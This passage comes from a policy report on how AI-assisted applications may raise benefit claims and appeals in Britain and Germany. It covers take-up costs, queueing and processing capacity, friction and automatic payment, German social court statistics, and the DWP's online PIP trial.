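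The numbers are invented, but the problem is plausible. Pension Credit is for older people, and some of the PIP claimants the DWP interviewed had language difficulties or trouble with the online system. Muse has a free tier, so price may matter less than confidence, eyesight or having someone nearby to help. Charities and relatives could narrow the gap by using the tools on claimants' behalf. Nationwide offers its service by telephone, which suits people who would never open a chatbot.

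AI could also put people who apply without it at a disadvantage. If decision-makers get used to answers that address every PIP activity in order, they may start to see a short handwritten answer as a sign of a weak claim. The fixed points system should limit this, though assessors still have to judge which description fits the claimant.

Even confident users can get bad advice from a chatbot. In Scotland, new claimants have applied for Adult Disability Payment instead of PIP since August 2022, so a chatbot that relies on older British guidance could send a Scottish claimant to the wrong agency. Some people the DWP interviewed had wrongly believed the department would contact their doctor. If a chatbot repeated that mistake, a claimant might send no medical evidence and lose. Encouraging everybody to challenge a decision is also risky, because the DWP reconsiders the whole case and can lower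 an award as well as raise it.

The most damaging mistake a chatbot can make may be telling an entitled person that they don't qualify. An official might catch a false statement on a form, but someone the chatbot discourages never applies, so no agency has a record of the error. Developers who make their tools more cautious to prevent weak claims could easily make this mistake more common.

### What full take-up would cost

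Governments can come to rely on low take-up without intending to. Spending on a benefit is roughly the number of entitled people times the share who claim times the average award. A forecaster usually starts from the people already receiving the benefit and estimates how many will join and leave. Entitled people who have never claimed cost nothing, so they barely appear in the forecast. If they all apply, spending goes over budget even though the rules haven't changed.

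Each percentage point of extra Pension Credit take-up would cost about £55 million a year, based on Age UK's figures and assuming that new claimants would receive the same average amount as everyone now missing out. Closing half the take-up gap would cost just over £1 billion a year. People who get Pension Credit can also get other help, including a council tax discount and a free TV licence if they are over 75, so the full cost would be higher.

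PIP forecasts also depend on how people are expected to behave. IFS's *New disability benefit awards continue to fall* reports that the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official forecaster, expected new awards to settle at a lower level, though the IFS thought it too early to say whether they would. Scope recalls that the government expected replacing an older disability benefit with PIP to save £1.5 billion a year by 2016–17, but that the OBR found in 2017 that the change had saved nothing.

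None of this is an argument against paying people what the law promises them, but better access may not last. If ministers respond to the higher cost by tightening the criteria, some of the people whom AI helped to claim could lose their awards. Lyon and Alencar would probably consider tighter criteria overdue. Supporters of easier access could reply that Parliament should debate and vote on narrower criteria instead of relying on a difficult form to limit claims.

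Governments can also raise take-up without AI. Scotland pays its Child Winter Heating Payment automatically to young people who already receive certain disability benefits. This works only when the agency already has the information it needs, and it does not have that for a first PIP claim. The Timms Review aims to make that first claim easier, but Gopal (2026) points out in *The future of Personal Independence Payments* that the review's remit did not include spending on PIP. Ministers still have to decide whether to pay for the extra awards.

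## The view that the problem is processing capacity more than honesty

On the third view, agencies employ enough staff for the number of people who used to get through the form. If many more get through, agencies will fall behind, whether the extra claims are of doubtful merit, as Policy Exchange fears, or come from honest people who qualify, as supporters of easier access hope.

Freedman's *Drowning in slop* (2026) applies this argument to the whole British state, which designed many procedures on the assumption that few of the people who could use them would. *When AI floods government services* (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, likewise says that governments design services around an expected level of use. Route Fifty's *AI risks creating a ‘demand machine’ for governments, report warns* says that the American think tank New America calls AI a "demand machine" because it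 brings out needs that friction used to hide.

### How a small rise becomes a long queue

Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims a week and can decide 1,050. If claims rise by 10%, to 1,100, the office leaves 50 undecided each week. After a year it has a backlog of 2,600, or about two and a half weeks' work. If claims then fell back to 1,000, the office would need another year to catch up.

Managers might get little warning before a backlog starts to grow. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula in which the average wait before work starts on a case is proportional to $\rho/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the share of the team's capacity in use. That ratio is 20 at 1,000 claims a week and 104 at 1,040, so a 4% rise makes the wait about five times as long. But in an office this size, the wait would only grow from less than an hour to about half a working day if the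 time per decision varies moderately, so the rise could go almost unnoticed. A 10% rise would exceed the team's capacity of 1,050 claims a week, and the queue would grow for as long as the surge lasts.

The length of each claim also matters. If AI makes claims wordier and each takes 10% longer to decide, the office can decide only about 955 a week, and the backlog grows by 45 a week even with no extra claimants. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), from the British civic technology charity mySociety, notes that AI can make submissions longer and fill them with non-existent law, but can also make them clearer and more complete. If clearer claims took 5% less time, the office could decide 1,105 a week and absorb the whole 10% rise in claims.

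Britain's tribunals had nearly 330,000 open appeals against decisions by the state in early 2026, double the pre-pandemic level, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies. The institute attributes the backlog mainly to growth in appeals, because the number of cases resolved per sitting day has been fairly stable in recent years. It calculates that about 13% more sitting days over four years could have offset the rise in social security appeals.

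Demand is only part of the explanation, since an agency can run short of capacity with or without AI. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal statistics quarterly January to March 2026* (2026) shows that social security and child support appeals rose by 10% in 2025–26, while the number the tribunal closed fell by 14%. The fall in completed cases probably lengthened the queue more than the extra appeals did that year.

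### Which services are most exposed

In August 2026 Schmitz and colleagues published a risk matrix that rates a service by how likely a surge is and how severe it would be. Five of its 13 factors concern likelihood. A surge is more likely if AI agents are capable and widely available, if they can easily use the service's website or form, if applying takes a lot of effort, and if success is worth a lot.

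The severity of a surge depends partly on how much extra work the agency can absorb. Standardised data and digital identity help because software can process some cases without a person reading them. Severity also depends on how much room the government has to respond. It has less room if the law requires officials to answer every request, if budgets and entitlements are hard to change, or if each successful claim leads to a large payment. A budget that assumes low take-up also makes a surge more severe, and Schmitz and colleagues say the DWP explicitly bases its benefit budgets on past take-up.

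Proponents of this view think the near-term risk is highest for valuable services that are hard to apply for. Most people who want a valuable benefit that is easy to claim have probably applied already, and few people will bother with a hard form for £20, even when a chatbot does the writing. But a valuable benefit with a hard form may have many potential claimants who would apply if they didn't have to fill in the form themselves.

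PIP fits this description well, since awards are large and officials have to judge long written answers. But unlike information requests, PIP is limited to one award per person, so an agent can't file hundreds of claims for the same claimant. A surge in Pension Credit claims would be easier to process because the rules are mostly about money, though it could still be expensive.

The matrix is a sensible checklist, but nobody has yet shown that it predicts surges. Schmitz and colleagues built it largely from theory and earlier surges, and did not use it to score their own 84 cases. They also acknowledge that the pattern in their worst cases may partly reflect which surges officials notice.

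### Four ways to respond

Schmitz and colleagues describe two ways to suppress demand and two ways to increase capacity.

| Response | Examples | Speed | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add friction | Fees; in-person appointments; limits on claims per person; closing online forms | Fast, even during a surge | Keeps out entitled people, especially poorer and less digitally confident ones |
| Cut the expected benefit | Lower payments; narrower criteria; fines for failed applications | Depends on legislation | Can increase poverty; may not reduce the workload |
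| Redesign the service | Structured forms; digital identity; payment without application | Years, sometimes decades | High initial spending; new laws; coordination between agencies |
| Use AI in processing | Sorting claims; writing letters; deciding routine cases | Single tools are already in use; wider use lacks precedent | Bias; dependence on suppliers; legal limits on automated decisions |

Friction suits an overloaded agency because deterring a few people is enough. The office in the example needs to lose only 50 of its 1,100 weekly claims to stop its backlog growing. Losing strong claims shortens the queue as much as losing weak ones, so an office that watches only its backlog will not notice if it is turning away entitled people. But many jurisdictions ban fees for welfare applications, and capping the number of claims does not make them shorter.

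Claimants can't use better AI to get round a benefit cut, but the cut might have to be enormous. In the earlier PIP example, where software reduced the cost of applying from £400 to £40, the government would have to cut a £4,000 award to £400 to deter the same people as before. Narrowing the eligibility criteria would be more practical because it lowers the chance of success instead of the award, but people who don't understand the new rules may apply anyway.

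Using AI to process claims helps only if it saves staff time overall. Bartolucci and Vivo express this as

$$r + p\,\mu < \tau,$$

where $r$ is the time a person spends reviewing the AI's draft, $p$ is the chance that an error gets past them, $\mu$ is the average time it takes to put such an error right, and $\tau$ is the time a person needs to do the case without AI.

Suppose an official takes 60 minutes to decide a claim, or 30 minutes to review an AI draft, and each missed error takes four hours to fix. If 10% of the drafts contain a missed error, a claim with an AI draft takes 54 minutes on average. If 15% do, it takes 66 minutes, and using AI makes the backlog worse. Even at 54 minutes, the office would have to use AI drafts for more than 45% of its 1,100 claims to keep up.

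Bartolucci and Vivo also show why busy reviewers may check less. Time spent on one draft delays all the other cases, so as the queue grows it makes sense to let more moderately risky drafts through unchecked. Their model is general and they did not test it on benefit decisions, but the danger for claimants seems real. If the AI wrongly refuses somebody who then gives up, the agency never spends the four hours. The AI may look efficient because people don't appeal. Chatbots that help them appeal would return more of those errors to the agency.

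An agency can also hire more people. Schmitz and colleagues mention this only briefly because budgets are tight, but it probably deserves more attention. The office in the example would need about 5% more capacity, and the tribunals' 13% is not outlandish either. The Institute for Fiscal Studies accepts that the money may be hard to find but says extra capacity is less likely to restrict access to justice. It adds that better decisions earlier could reduce appeals without deterring anyone with a good case.

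### Whether friction contains a surge or starts an arms race

Schmitz and colleagues do not expect public services to collapse. Friction has contained earlier surges that followed new technology, and they think it will usually work again, though it will make services harder to access. They expect governments to fall back on it because nothing else is quick enough once a surge has started. So far, governments have introduced AI tools more often than friction, in 21 of the 84 cases compared with 14. The forecast could still be right, because most of those surges were moderate and did not force officials to act quickly.

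Loosemore is much more pessimistic about friction. In *Flood warning* (Computer Weekly, April 2026), Loosemore described asking an AI agent whether a house's council tax band, which determines its local tax, was fair. The agent reported that the band was higher than the neighbours' and suggested what it could do next. Loosemore stopped it, but estimated that an appeal would have taken one click and cost about 12p. Loosemore argued that if the government responded by adding friction, it would start an AI arms race with its citizens that both sides would lose.

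The 12p is a guess about an appeal that the agent never wrote or filed. Still, the example shows why some friction could backfire. If an agency added ten written questions to a form, they might take someone without AI two more hours, worth £26 at £13 an hour, but cost an agent's user only a few pence. The questions would mostly deter people without AI, and the agency would have more to read.

This would be a bad policy, but not quite an arms race, because the AI users' effort would hardly rise. It would become an arms race if the agency kept replacing checks that AI agents had learned to pass and claimants had to keep paying for better agents. But a better agent doesn't reduce a fee, and software can't attend an appointment in an office. Loosemore's argument is therefore strongest against online obstacles, and Schmitz and colleagues agree that some of these are losing their value. For example,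 CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, no longer reliably identify humans.

In October, *The end to governing in prose* (Loosemore, 2026) extended the argument to phone and video calls. AI can already imitate people on both, so Loosemore thinks putting humans back into the process would help for a few months at most. Banning AI from calls would be awkward, because a disabled person might reasonably need one to speak for them. This is a serious problem for remote assessments but not for face-to-face ones.

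mySociety makes a distinction that counts against a general arms race over benefits. In a planning dispute, one side's success is the other's failure, so both have a reason to send more and longer objections. Someone who wins PIP doesn't take it away from another claimant. Claimants do compete for officials' time, however, and they could end up competing for money too if the government fixed the total budget.

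The two forecasts overlap. Loosemore also expects governments to restrict appeals, probably by charging a fee, requiring a lawyer or adding some other obstacle, and expects people with good cases to suffer. Freedman warns that panicked attempts to suppress demand could hurt those who most need help. Loosemore, Freedman, and Schmitz and colleagues all fear that agencies will choose the quickest remedy because they have not prepared a better one.

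### Replacing the application

The first step in the slow remedy is to redesign the form so that claimants enter dates, amounts and choices from a list instead of writing an essay. Software can then check that the form is complete, and claimants can't use a chatbot to add pages of text. This saves reading time but doesn't ensure that the answers are true.

The agency can fill in what the government already knows, such as a person's age, address and earnings, and ask them to correct any errors. It needs reliable digital identity checks, or it might show someone's income to a stranger. Pre-filled forms would help people who don't use AI as much as those who do, which makes them fairer than relying on claimants to find their own AI tools.

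Finally, the agency can stop requiring an application. Loosemore proposes that, with people's consent, the government should tell them what it thinks they are entitled to and ask whether it has made a mistake. Loosemore thinks the State Pension mostly works this way already and that tax returns are starting to. TNO goes further and suggests that agencies could pay some benefits automatically. If the office in the example could do this for one in ten of its 1,100 weekly claims, it would have 990 left to process, which it could manage.

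Whether this is possible depends mainly on what the agency can look up.

| Benefit | What decides entitlement | Could the agency pay without an application? |
|---|---|---|
| State Pension | Age and contribution record | Yes, in most cases |
| Scotland's Child Winter Heating Payment | Age and receipt of certain disability benefits | Yes, and Scotland already does |
| Pension Credit | Income, savings and household | Sometimes, but an offer that the pensioner can correct would be safer |
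| Unemployment benefits | Past earnings, a lost job and often a search for new work | Only in part, because records may not show why a job ended or whether someone is looking for another |
| PIP | How a condition affects daily activities | Not for a first claim |
| Access to Work | What support someone needs in a particular job | No |

Automatic payment also moves the risk of error from the form to the records. If tax records are out of date, the agency could pay thousands of people the wrong amount before anyone complains. A thief who can change the bank details on a record can steal payments without writing a convincing claim.

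Software also needs exact rules, and Loosemore fears that officials will lose the freedom to consider unusual circumstances. For PIP, the government could, for instance, pay everyone with a particular diagnosis. Decisions would be quick, but people with mild symptoms would get money they don't need. As long as PIP depends on what claimants can do, the DWP will need enough people to judge each case.

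## Whether AI is already raising the number of claims and appeals

All three views assume that AI will bring agencies more work. Appeals against benefit decisions are rising quickly in Germany, where several courts think AI is part of the reason. Evidence from other countries is patchier, and very little evidence from any country suggests that AI has increased first claims.

### Eighty-four suspected surges

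Schmitz and colleagues ran the broadest search for such effects, which produced a dataset of 84 cases. The search covered 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries, including Brazil, Estonia, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. The researchers used a language model with web search to list 2,288 services that AI-assisted requests might be straining. They then used models to collect evidence on most of these services and to criticise the results, and Schmitz decided which cases to keep.

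Each case had to pass three tests. First, AI could make requests easier to make in a specific way, such as by drafting a complaint that people can submit online. Second, the evidence that demand had changed had to include more than volume figures. Third, an official or a reputable outside source had to have linked the change to AI. Fewer than 4% of the services passed all three tests, and most of the others failed the third.

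Officials named AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. The dataset lists nine cases under benefits and social protection, which slightly understates how many concern benefits, because it lists Germany's social courts under justice and a Brazilian disability benefit under employment.

Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim. They have yearly volumes for only 25 cases, and some of those series began rising before ChatGPT appeared. They argue that any other explanation would have to account for why many officials in different countries wrongly blamed AI. Their selection of cases weakens this argument, because they kept only cases in which somebody had blamed AI and didn't count services where AI was easy to use but demand stayed flat.

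The dataset is better evidence that requests are getting longer or more complex (76 cases) than that their number is rising (50 cases). In most cases, people still filed the AI-written text themselves. The data predate Muse and Dots.

### Germany's social courts

Germany has separate courts for disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance. A claimant normally files an objection with the agency first and can then sue. Claimants pay no court fees and don't need a lawyer. If they can't wait for a judgment, they can apply for an urgent order, for which they only have to show that they are probably entitled and that the matter is urgent. At Sozialgericht Duisburg, the social court for an area of about 2.3 million people, urgent cases took 1.65 months on average in 2025 and ordinary suits took 13.65 months.

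The number of new cases in German social courts had been falling for years. The courts received 182,099 fewer in 2024 than in 2010, according to the welfare association VdK (2026). In 2025 new cases rose in every place in the table below, although the increase had begun earlier in Berlin and Gelsenkirchen. The figures come from Duisburg and four other publications: Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026), Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg's *Bilanz 2025* (2026) and Sächsisches Landessozialgericht's *Jahrespressebericht der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025*.

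| Area | New cases, 2024 | New cases, 2025 | Rise | The court's comment on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse | 17,067 | 20,330 | 19% | Submissions are much longer |
| Berlin | 20,049 | 23,265 | 16% | None |
| Gelsenkirchen | 6,636 | 7,653 | 15% | Use is moderate but clearly growing |
| Duisburg | 9,570 | 10,850 | 13% | Largely behind the jump in urgent cases |
| Brandenburg | 9,888 | 10,758 | 9% | None |
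| Saxony | 13,918 | 15,063 | 8% | None |

Together these courts received 14% more cases. Schmitz and colleagues mention a 55% rise in caseload at some German social courts, far above any total in the table. Urgent cases alone come closer, rising 53% in Duisburg and 42% in Gelsenkirchen.

The increase in Hesse began in the second quarter of 2025. In the first quarter, its courts had received 4,193 new cases, about as many as a year earlier. New cases were 19% higher than a year earlier in the second quarter, about 20% higher in the third, 34% higher in the fourth and 46% higher, at 6,138, in the first quarter of 2026. Urgent cases rose from 15% of new cases in 2025 to 23% in the first quarter of 2026. That works out at about 1,400 urgent cases, compared with an average of about 760 a quarter in 2025.

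Cases about basic income support, the means-tested benefit for jobseekers then called Bürgergeld, rose by 42% in Hesse in 2025 and accounted for 45% of the overall increase. Unemployment insurance cases rose by 29% and pension cases by 9%, while accident insurance cases hardly changed.

Hesse received 27,879 cases in 2018, far more than in 2025 even after this rise. VdK explains that billing disputes between hospitals and health insurers caused waves of lawsuits in 2018 and 2019, which had nothing to do with people claiming benefits. Because those lawsuits make 2018 a misleading comparison, Hesse's figures without health insurance are more useful.

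| New cases in Hesse | 2018 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 27,879 | 18,593 | 17,067 | 20,330 |
| Health insurance | 10,720 | 4,703 | 2,798 | 3,117 |
| Everything else | 17,159 | 13,890 | 14,269 | 17,213 |
| Basic income support (part of "everything else") | 6,136 | 3,425 | 3,461 | 4,927 |

Excluding health insurance cases, Hesse's courts received slightly more cases in 2025 than in 2018. Basic income cases were still below their 2018 level and below the 5,058 received in 2020. The courts have therefore handled about this many benefit cases before, without chatbots. The speed of the increase is more unusual than its size, although at the rate of the first quarter of 2026, Hesse would receive about 24,500 cases in a year.

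### How far AI explains the German rise

The court in Duisburg blames AI most directly. Its urgent cases jumped in the second half of 2025, and remarkably many came from people without a lawyer. The court says applicants increasingly use free AI tools to write to it, some to overcome a language barrier and others because they can't find a lawyer. Judges regularly find invented rulings and laws in these letters.

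Invented rulings in a filing are good evidence that somebody used a chatbot, but the person might have filed without one. Someone facing eviction, for example, might have sent a short handwritten letter instead. Judges in Gelsenkirchen think AI helps write a considerable share of submissions about basic income support but plays only a minor role in pension cases. They base this estimate on experience because people rarely label AI-written text.

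The president of Hesse's higher social court (Hessisches Landessozialgericht) attributes the rise in cases mainly to a weak economy and higher living costs, which lead more people to claim benefits. He mentions AI mainly as a reason each case takes more work. Hardship fits the concentration in basic income cases quite well and could also explain the urgency, since someone who can't pay this month's rent can't wait a year for a judgment.

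Hardship explains some other figures less well. In Saxony, cases about severe disability status rose by about 26%. This status mainly brings tax relief and protection at work, so hardship is a less obvious reason to sue over it. Pension cases there fell by about 5%.

A reform of basic income support, with stricter penalties and closer checks on savings and housing costs, took effect on 1 July 2026. That was too late to have directly caused the surge in 2025 and early 2026, but courts expect it to add cases from now on. Smaller changes may have contributed to the earlier surge. For example, the court in Duisburg handled many disputes, most of them urgent, about assistants for disabled children in nurseries after a regional authority changed how it approved them.

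Germany also has too few lawyers who take benefit cases. The shortage could increase the use of AI without increasing the number of disputes, because people who would once have hired a lawyer now write to the court themselves. Lawyers discourage some hopeless cases, so the shortage may also increase the number of suits even if nobody uses a chatbot.

The neighbouring courts of Duisburg and Gelsenkirchen allow a rough check of AI's effect. People in both areas can use the same chatbots, and urgent cases rose by similar amounts at both courts. But total cases about basic income support, social assistance and asylum seekers' benefits rose by about 36% in Gelsenkirchen and only about 10% in Duisburg. AI alone can't easily explain this gap, so local conditions or decisions probably matter a lot.

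In Duisburg, ordinary suits over basic income support rose by 1%, while urgent cases rose by 45%. If AI only made writing easier, we might expect both to grow. One possible explanation is that chatbots suggest asking for an urgent order even when a case doesn't need one. Judges in Gelsenkirchen see people file many applications, including for urgent orders, as a precaution and without any reason in the particular case. Duisburg's 728 urgent basic income cases in 2025 were still fewer than the 1,273 it received in 2016.

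AI has probably added a substantial number of urgent cases, but its effect on ordinary suits is much less clear. The courts could learn more by counting new cases separately for people with and without lawyers. Both groups should grow if hardship is the main cause, but most of the growth should come from people without lawyers if the main cause is AI. The lawyer shortage would produce some of the same pattern. To help distinguish its effect from that of AI, the courts could ask a random sample of people without lawyers how they wrote their applications and what they would have done without AI.

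### More objections in 2026

Germany's job centres, which pay basic income support, received 501,667 objections in 2025, according to Federal Employment Agency figures in osna.fm's *Jobless Benefits Disputes and Lawsuits Surge in Germany*. That was 78,310 more than in 2024, a rise of about 18%. Lawsuits against job centres rose 9% to 53,164. An objection is easier to file than a lawsuit, so the larger rise in objections fits the idea that AI increases filings most where people only need to send a letter.

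Growth was faster in 2026. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) cites figures from three organisations that support claimants. From January to July, objections were 31% higher than a year earlier, lawsuits about 19% higher and urgent cases 125% higher. Urgent cases rose in all 16 German states and more than doubled in 12. Local decisions can't explain a rise in every state, but AI, the economy or national policy could.

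German news reports show the same disagreement about causes. *KI-erzeugte Schriftsätze, die zu nichts führen* (Rath, 2026) attributes the growth in urgent cases to AI. In an interview for the article, the president of the Federal Social Court warned that this growth could block the courts. *Eilverfahren gegen Jobcenter-Bescheide sprunghaft gestiegen* (Danielmeier, 2026) reports that supporters of claimants see the same increase as a sign of how desperate people are. In Hamburg, where objections have also risen, officials said they couldn't assess how people write their texts (*Hamburger Jobcenter registrieren mehr Widersprüche*, ntv, 2026). That seems to be as much as an agency can accurately say without asking the claimants.

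Other reports suggest the pressure is widespread. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Warum KI eine Klagewelle in Sachen Bürgergeld befeuert* reports a rise of almost 60% in urgent cases in Baden-Württemberg, and ntv's *KI führt zu deutlich mehr Klagen bei Sozialgerichten* (2026) describes a marked increase in lawsuits in Lower Saxony. *Antragsflut*, from the news agency dpa, says cases are also piling up at other agencies and at arbitration bodies, probably in part because consumers use AI. If so, problems specific to job centres can't fully explain the increase.

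### Longer letters and slower courts

Longer submissions also add to the courts' work. Schmitz and colleagues found that some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Judges in Hesse have to read long submissions that often get facts and citations wrong. When they ask for missing information, some people send an incomplete answer with several more pages of AI-written legal text. The court complains that people trust the chatbot on the law more than they trust the court.

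So far the courts have mostly coped. In 2025 Hesse's courts completed about 8% more cases than the year before, and their backlog grew by only 2%, to 26,254. Urgent cases took 1.2 months on average, down from 1.5, while ordinary suits took slightly longer than the year before, at 20.7 months. These figures don't include the much busier start of 2026.

Duisburg completed 8% fewer cases in 2025, mostly because it had 6% fewer judges, counted as full-time posts. Each judge completed about 353 cases, down 2% from 360 in 2024. New cases per judge rose by 21%, and about a third of that rise was due to the smaller staff.

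### Who wins

A low success rate in court is weak evidence that AI is encouraging hopeless cases, because most suits end without a court decision. In Hesse, courts decided only 22% of the suits that ended in 2025. Claimants won 10% of those decided suits fully and 6% partly. The remaining 78% of suits ended in a settlement, a concession by the agency, a withdrawal or an agreement that the dispute was over.

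Courts decided 53% of Hesse's urgent cases, and claimants had the same success rates in those decisions. About 85 in every 1,000 urgent cases therefore ended in at least a partial court win for the claimant.

Saxony's report shows how ordinary suits ended in more detail.

| How the suit ended in Saxony, 2025 | Suits |
|---|---|
| Full win in court | 484 |
| Partial win in court | 272 |
| Loss or other result in court | 2,807 |
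| Agency conceded | 1,403 |
| Settlement | 576 |
| Both sides declared the dispute over | 943 |
| Claimant withdrew | 5,643 |

Agencies conceded nearly twice as many suits as claimants won in court, even counting partial wins. Claimants got something in about 23% of the suits in the table, counting concessions, full or partial wins, and settlements. The true share could be higher, because some claimants may have withdrawn or agreed to end the dispute after the agency gave them what they wanted.

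Objections succeed more often than lawsuits decided in court. Job centres completed 476,728 objections in 2025 and changed the original decision in 147,213 of them, or 31%. According to Sell, about half of the successful objections were due to the job centre's mistakes or omissions. If even a tenth of the 78,310 extra objections succeed, about 7,800 more people will have a decision corrected, and job centres will have to process about 70,000 more unsuccessful objections.

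Determining whether cases have become weaker requires comparing these 2025 rates with those from earlier years. In Saxony, claimants won at least partly in 23.4% of the suits that courts decided in 2024 and 21.2% in 2025. But suits that ended in a full judgment had taken 34 months on average, so most of them began before the number of new cases started rising.

Urgent cases are a better test because they take about a month. The success rate in urgent decisions in Saxony fell from 26.1% to 24.4%, but there were only 905 such decisions in 2025, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The rate also varies a lot from year to year, having jumped from 27.1% in 2021 to 37.3% in 2022.

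The result also depends on which cases are counted. Saxony's courts decided 49% of urgent cases in 2024 and 58% in 2025, with a larger share ending without a decision in 2024. As a share of all completed urgent cases, wins in court rose slightly, from about 13% to about 14%, so these figures could just as easily be used to argue that claimants were doing better.

Even a reliable fall of this size could mean very different things. Suppose a court used to decide 1,000 urgent cases, of which 26% succeeded, and now decides 1,080, of which 24.4% succeed. The number of wins rises only from 260 to about 264, so if the original cases did as well as before, only about 4 of the 80 extra ones succeeded. If the success rate had stayed at 26%, about 21 of them would have. Saxony's figures aren't enough to distinguish between these two possibilities.

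In Duisburg, 17% of suits over basic income support fully or partly succeeded in 2025, compared with 33% of all suits. Judges also suspect the most AI use in basic income cases. But the court gives no rates for earlier years, and claimants may have done worse in these cases long before chatbots. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI has improved people's chances in the social courts.

### Appeals and claims in Britain and America

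According to one claim, UK benefit appeals have risen by more than 60% since 2022, but the Ministry of Justice recorded a rise of only 10% in social security and child support appeals in 2025–26. If the 60% covers the period up to the end of that year, appeals must already have risen by about 45% before it began. AI tools were improving and spreading throughout, so if they were the main cause, we would expect faster growth towards the end. The rise may also look larger because 2022 came soon after the pandemic and may have been an unusually quiet year.

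Appeals can rise because the DWP makes more decisions, even if claimants are no more likely to appeal. About 7% of first PIP decisions after an assessment between 2021 and 2025 led to an appeal. At that rate, 100,000 decisions lead to 7,000 appeals and 160,000 lead to 11,200, an increase of 60%. If decisions rise by 30% instead, the share appealed has to rise only to about 8.6% to produce the same increase.

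We would need the share of refusals that led to an appeal in each year, for each benefit, to test whether AI has had an effect. The five-year average for PIP does not show change over time. Even a rising share could reflect worse decisions or more help from charities rather than AI.

Successful new PIP claims do not appear to be surging. The Institute for Fiscal Studies reported that new disability benefit awards were falling, and only 37% of new PIP claims succeeded in the quarter to April 2026. But awards are a poor measure of how many people AI is encouraging to apply, because applications can rise while awards fall. For example, if claims rose by 10% while the success rate fell from 45% to 37%, awards would drop by about 10%.

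In the United States, disability claims fell by 7% in early 2025, even though Americans could use the same chatbots as everyone else. Any increase caused by AI was therefore smaller than the decrease from other causes. But claims might have fallen further without AI, and a few months is too short a period to show whether AI is raising them.

The American evidence is stronger for the courts. Shah and Levy (2026) studied people who bring cases in US federal courts without a lawyer. According to Schmitz and colleagues, the study found a "dramatic increase" since 2022 in both the share of cases involving such people and the average length of those cases. Court filings are public, so researchers can look for AI use in the texts themselves instead of relying on officials' impressions. This is harder in most benefit systems, where claims are confidential.

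The timing fits the spread of chatbots, and we would expect chatbots to produce longer filings. The rising share of cases brought without lawyers is harder to interpret, because it can also rise when lawyers bring fewer cases. If 10 of 100 cases come from people without lawyers, and lawyers then bring 60 cases instead of 90, the share rises from 10% to 14% even though the number of people going to court alone hasn't changed. Benefit appeals are also only one of many kinds of dispute that federal courts hear. The result is good evidence that people are using courts differently, but it doesn't show how many more people are appealing against benefit decisions.

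### Why appeals may change before first claims

People who appeal already know the benefit exists, have a refusal letter to show a chatbot and usually face a deadline, whereas people who have never claimed may not know there is anything to ask about.

Appeals also suit current AI tools because they depend on written argument and rarely limit its length. In Germany, claimants pay no court fees for them. A chatbot can do less of the work of a first PIP claim, which involves a phone call and possibly an assessment. Each person can also make only one PIP claim at a time, whereas a court may receive a lawsuit, an urgent application and several requests for documents in the same dispute.

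But agencies could already be receiving many first claims that people would not have made without AI, without knowing it. A short form gives officials little reason to suspect that AI was used, unlike a long letter that cites a non-existent ruling.

Agents such as Muse and Dots could change the pattern, because they can look for benefits and fill in forms as well as write. The first full year of claims since their launch will end in autumn 2027. Agencies would have to record how people apply now, and compare benefits that agents can claim online with similar ones that still require a phone call or a visit, to detect the agents' effect.

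## Whether the claims added by easier applications are weaker

When an agency makes applying easier or harder, researchers can look for evidence of whether the added claims are weak by comparing the change in claims with the change in awards. The number of claims alone doesn't show this.

### Friction as a filter

*Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) makes the classic economic argument for friction. It calls a hassle that serves no purpose besides screening applicants an "ordeal". Suppose one person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit and another only 10. If applying reduces each person's wellbeing by 11 units, the second person doesn't apply, and the first still gains 89. The agency has sorted them without learning anything about either. The effort of applying is wasted, but the government can use the money it saves to pay the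 first person more.

This works best if the hassle burdens "impostors", their word for people the programme isn't meant for, much more than it burdens the intended recipients. One of their examples is a rule that recipients must do menial work for low pay. The work takes up time that somebody with undeclared earnings would otherwise spend making that money, but it is little loss to somebody with no better option.

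The argument can easily go the other way. Suppose the burden of the form is 105 units for the first person, because illness makes it exhausting, and only 5 for the second. Then the first person, who needs the benefit most, stays away and the second applies. Deshpande and Li (2019) note in *Who Is Screened Out?* that the original result holds when applying mainly takes time, which is worth more to people who can earn a lot, but can reverse when it takes mental effort. Behavioural economists add that poverty uses up attention, so poor people may fail to apply even when they would gain a great deal.

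The phone call that starts most PIP claims could filter people in both ways. The line is open only during working hours, which is awkward for people with jobs. The call also deters people whose anxiety makes phoning difficult, some of whom have strong claims. We therefore need to see what happens when people no longer have to call.

### The trial of online PIP claims

On 27 July 2023 the DWP let people in some English postcodes claim PIP entirely online, though they could still phone. The department's evaluation, *Apply for PIP Digital Self-Serve* (2026), describes the results. Lyon and Alencar drew on it for evidence of weaker claims.

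To choose the areas, the DWP ranked local authorities by past demand for PIP and took 30 from each of five points in the ranking. From each 30 it picked six test areas and 24 controls, with a spread of richer and poorer places in both. After matching these to postcodes and removing overlaps, it had 27 test clusters and 114 control clusters. The test clusters produce about 8% of PIP claims in England and Wales.

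The DWP then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the test areas with the change in the control areas. Suppose both groups of areas start with 1,000 claims a week. Claims in the control areas rise to 1,050, so something other than the website has raised them by 5%. Claims in the test areas rise to 1,250. Dividing 1,250 by 1,050 gives 1.19, so the website raised claims by 19%, not 25%.

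The method assumes that outcomes in the two groups would have risen and fallen together without the website. Total claims did so before the launch, so the assumption is fairly safe for them. It is less safe for rarer outcomes such as appeals, which vary a lot from week to week.

In the table below, a weekly cohort is everyone who registered a claim in a given week. The later stages cover fewer cohorts because claims take longer to reach them.

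| Outcome | Change due to the online route | 95% confidence interval | Weekly cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims registered | +19.1% | 15% to 23% | 92 |
| Referrals for a health assessment | +18.1% | 15% to 21% | 62 |
| Awards at the first decision | +4.5% | about 0% to 9% | 62 |
| All refusals | +35.5% | 31% to 40% | 62 |
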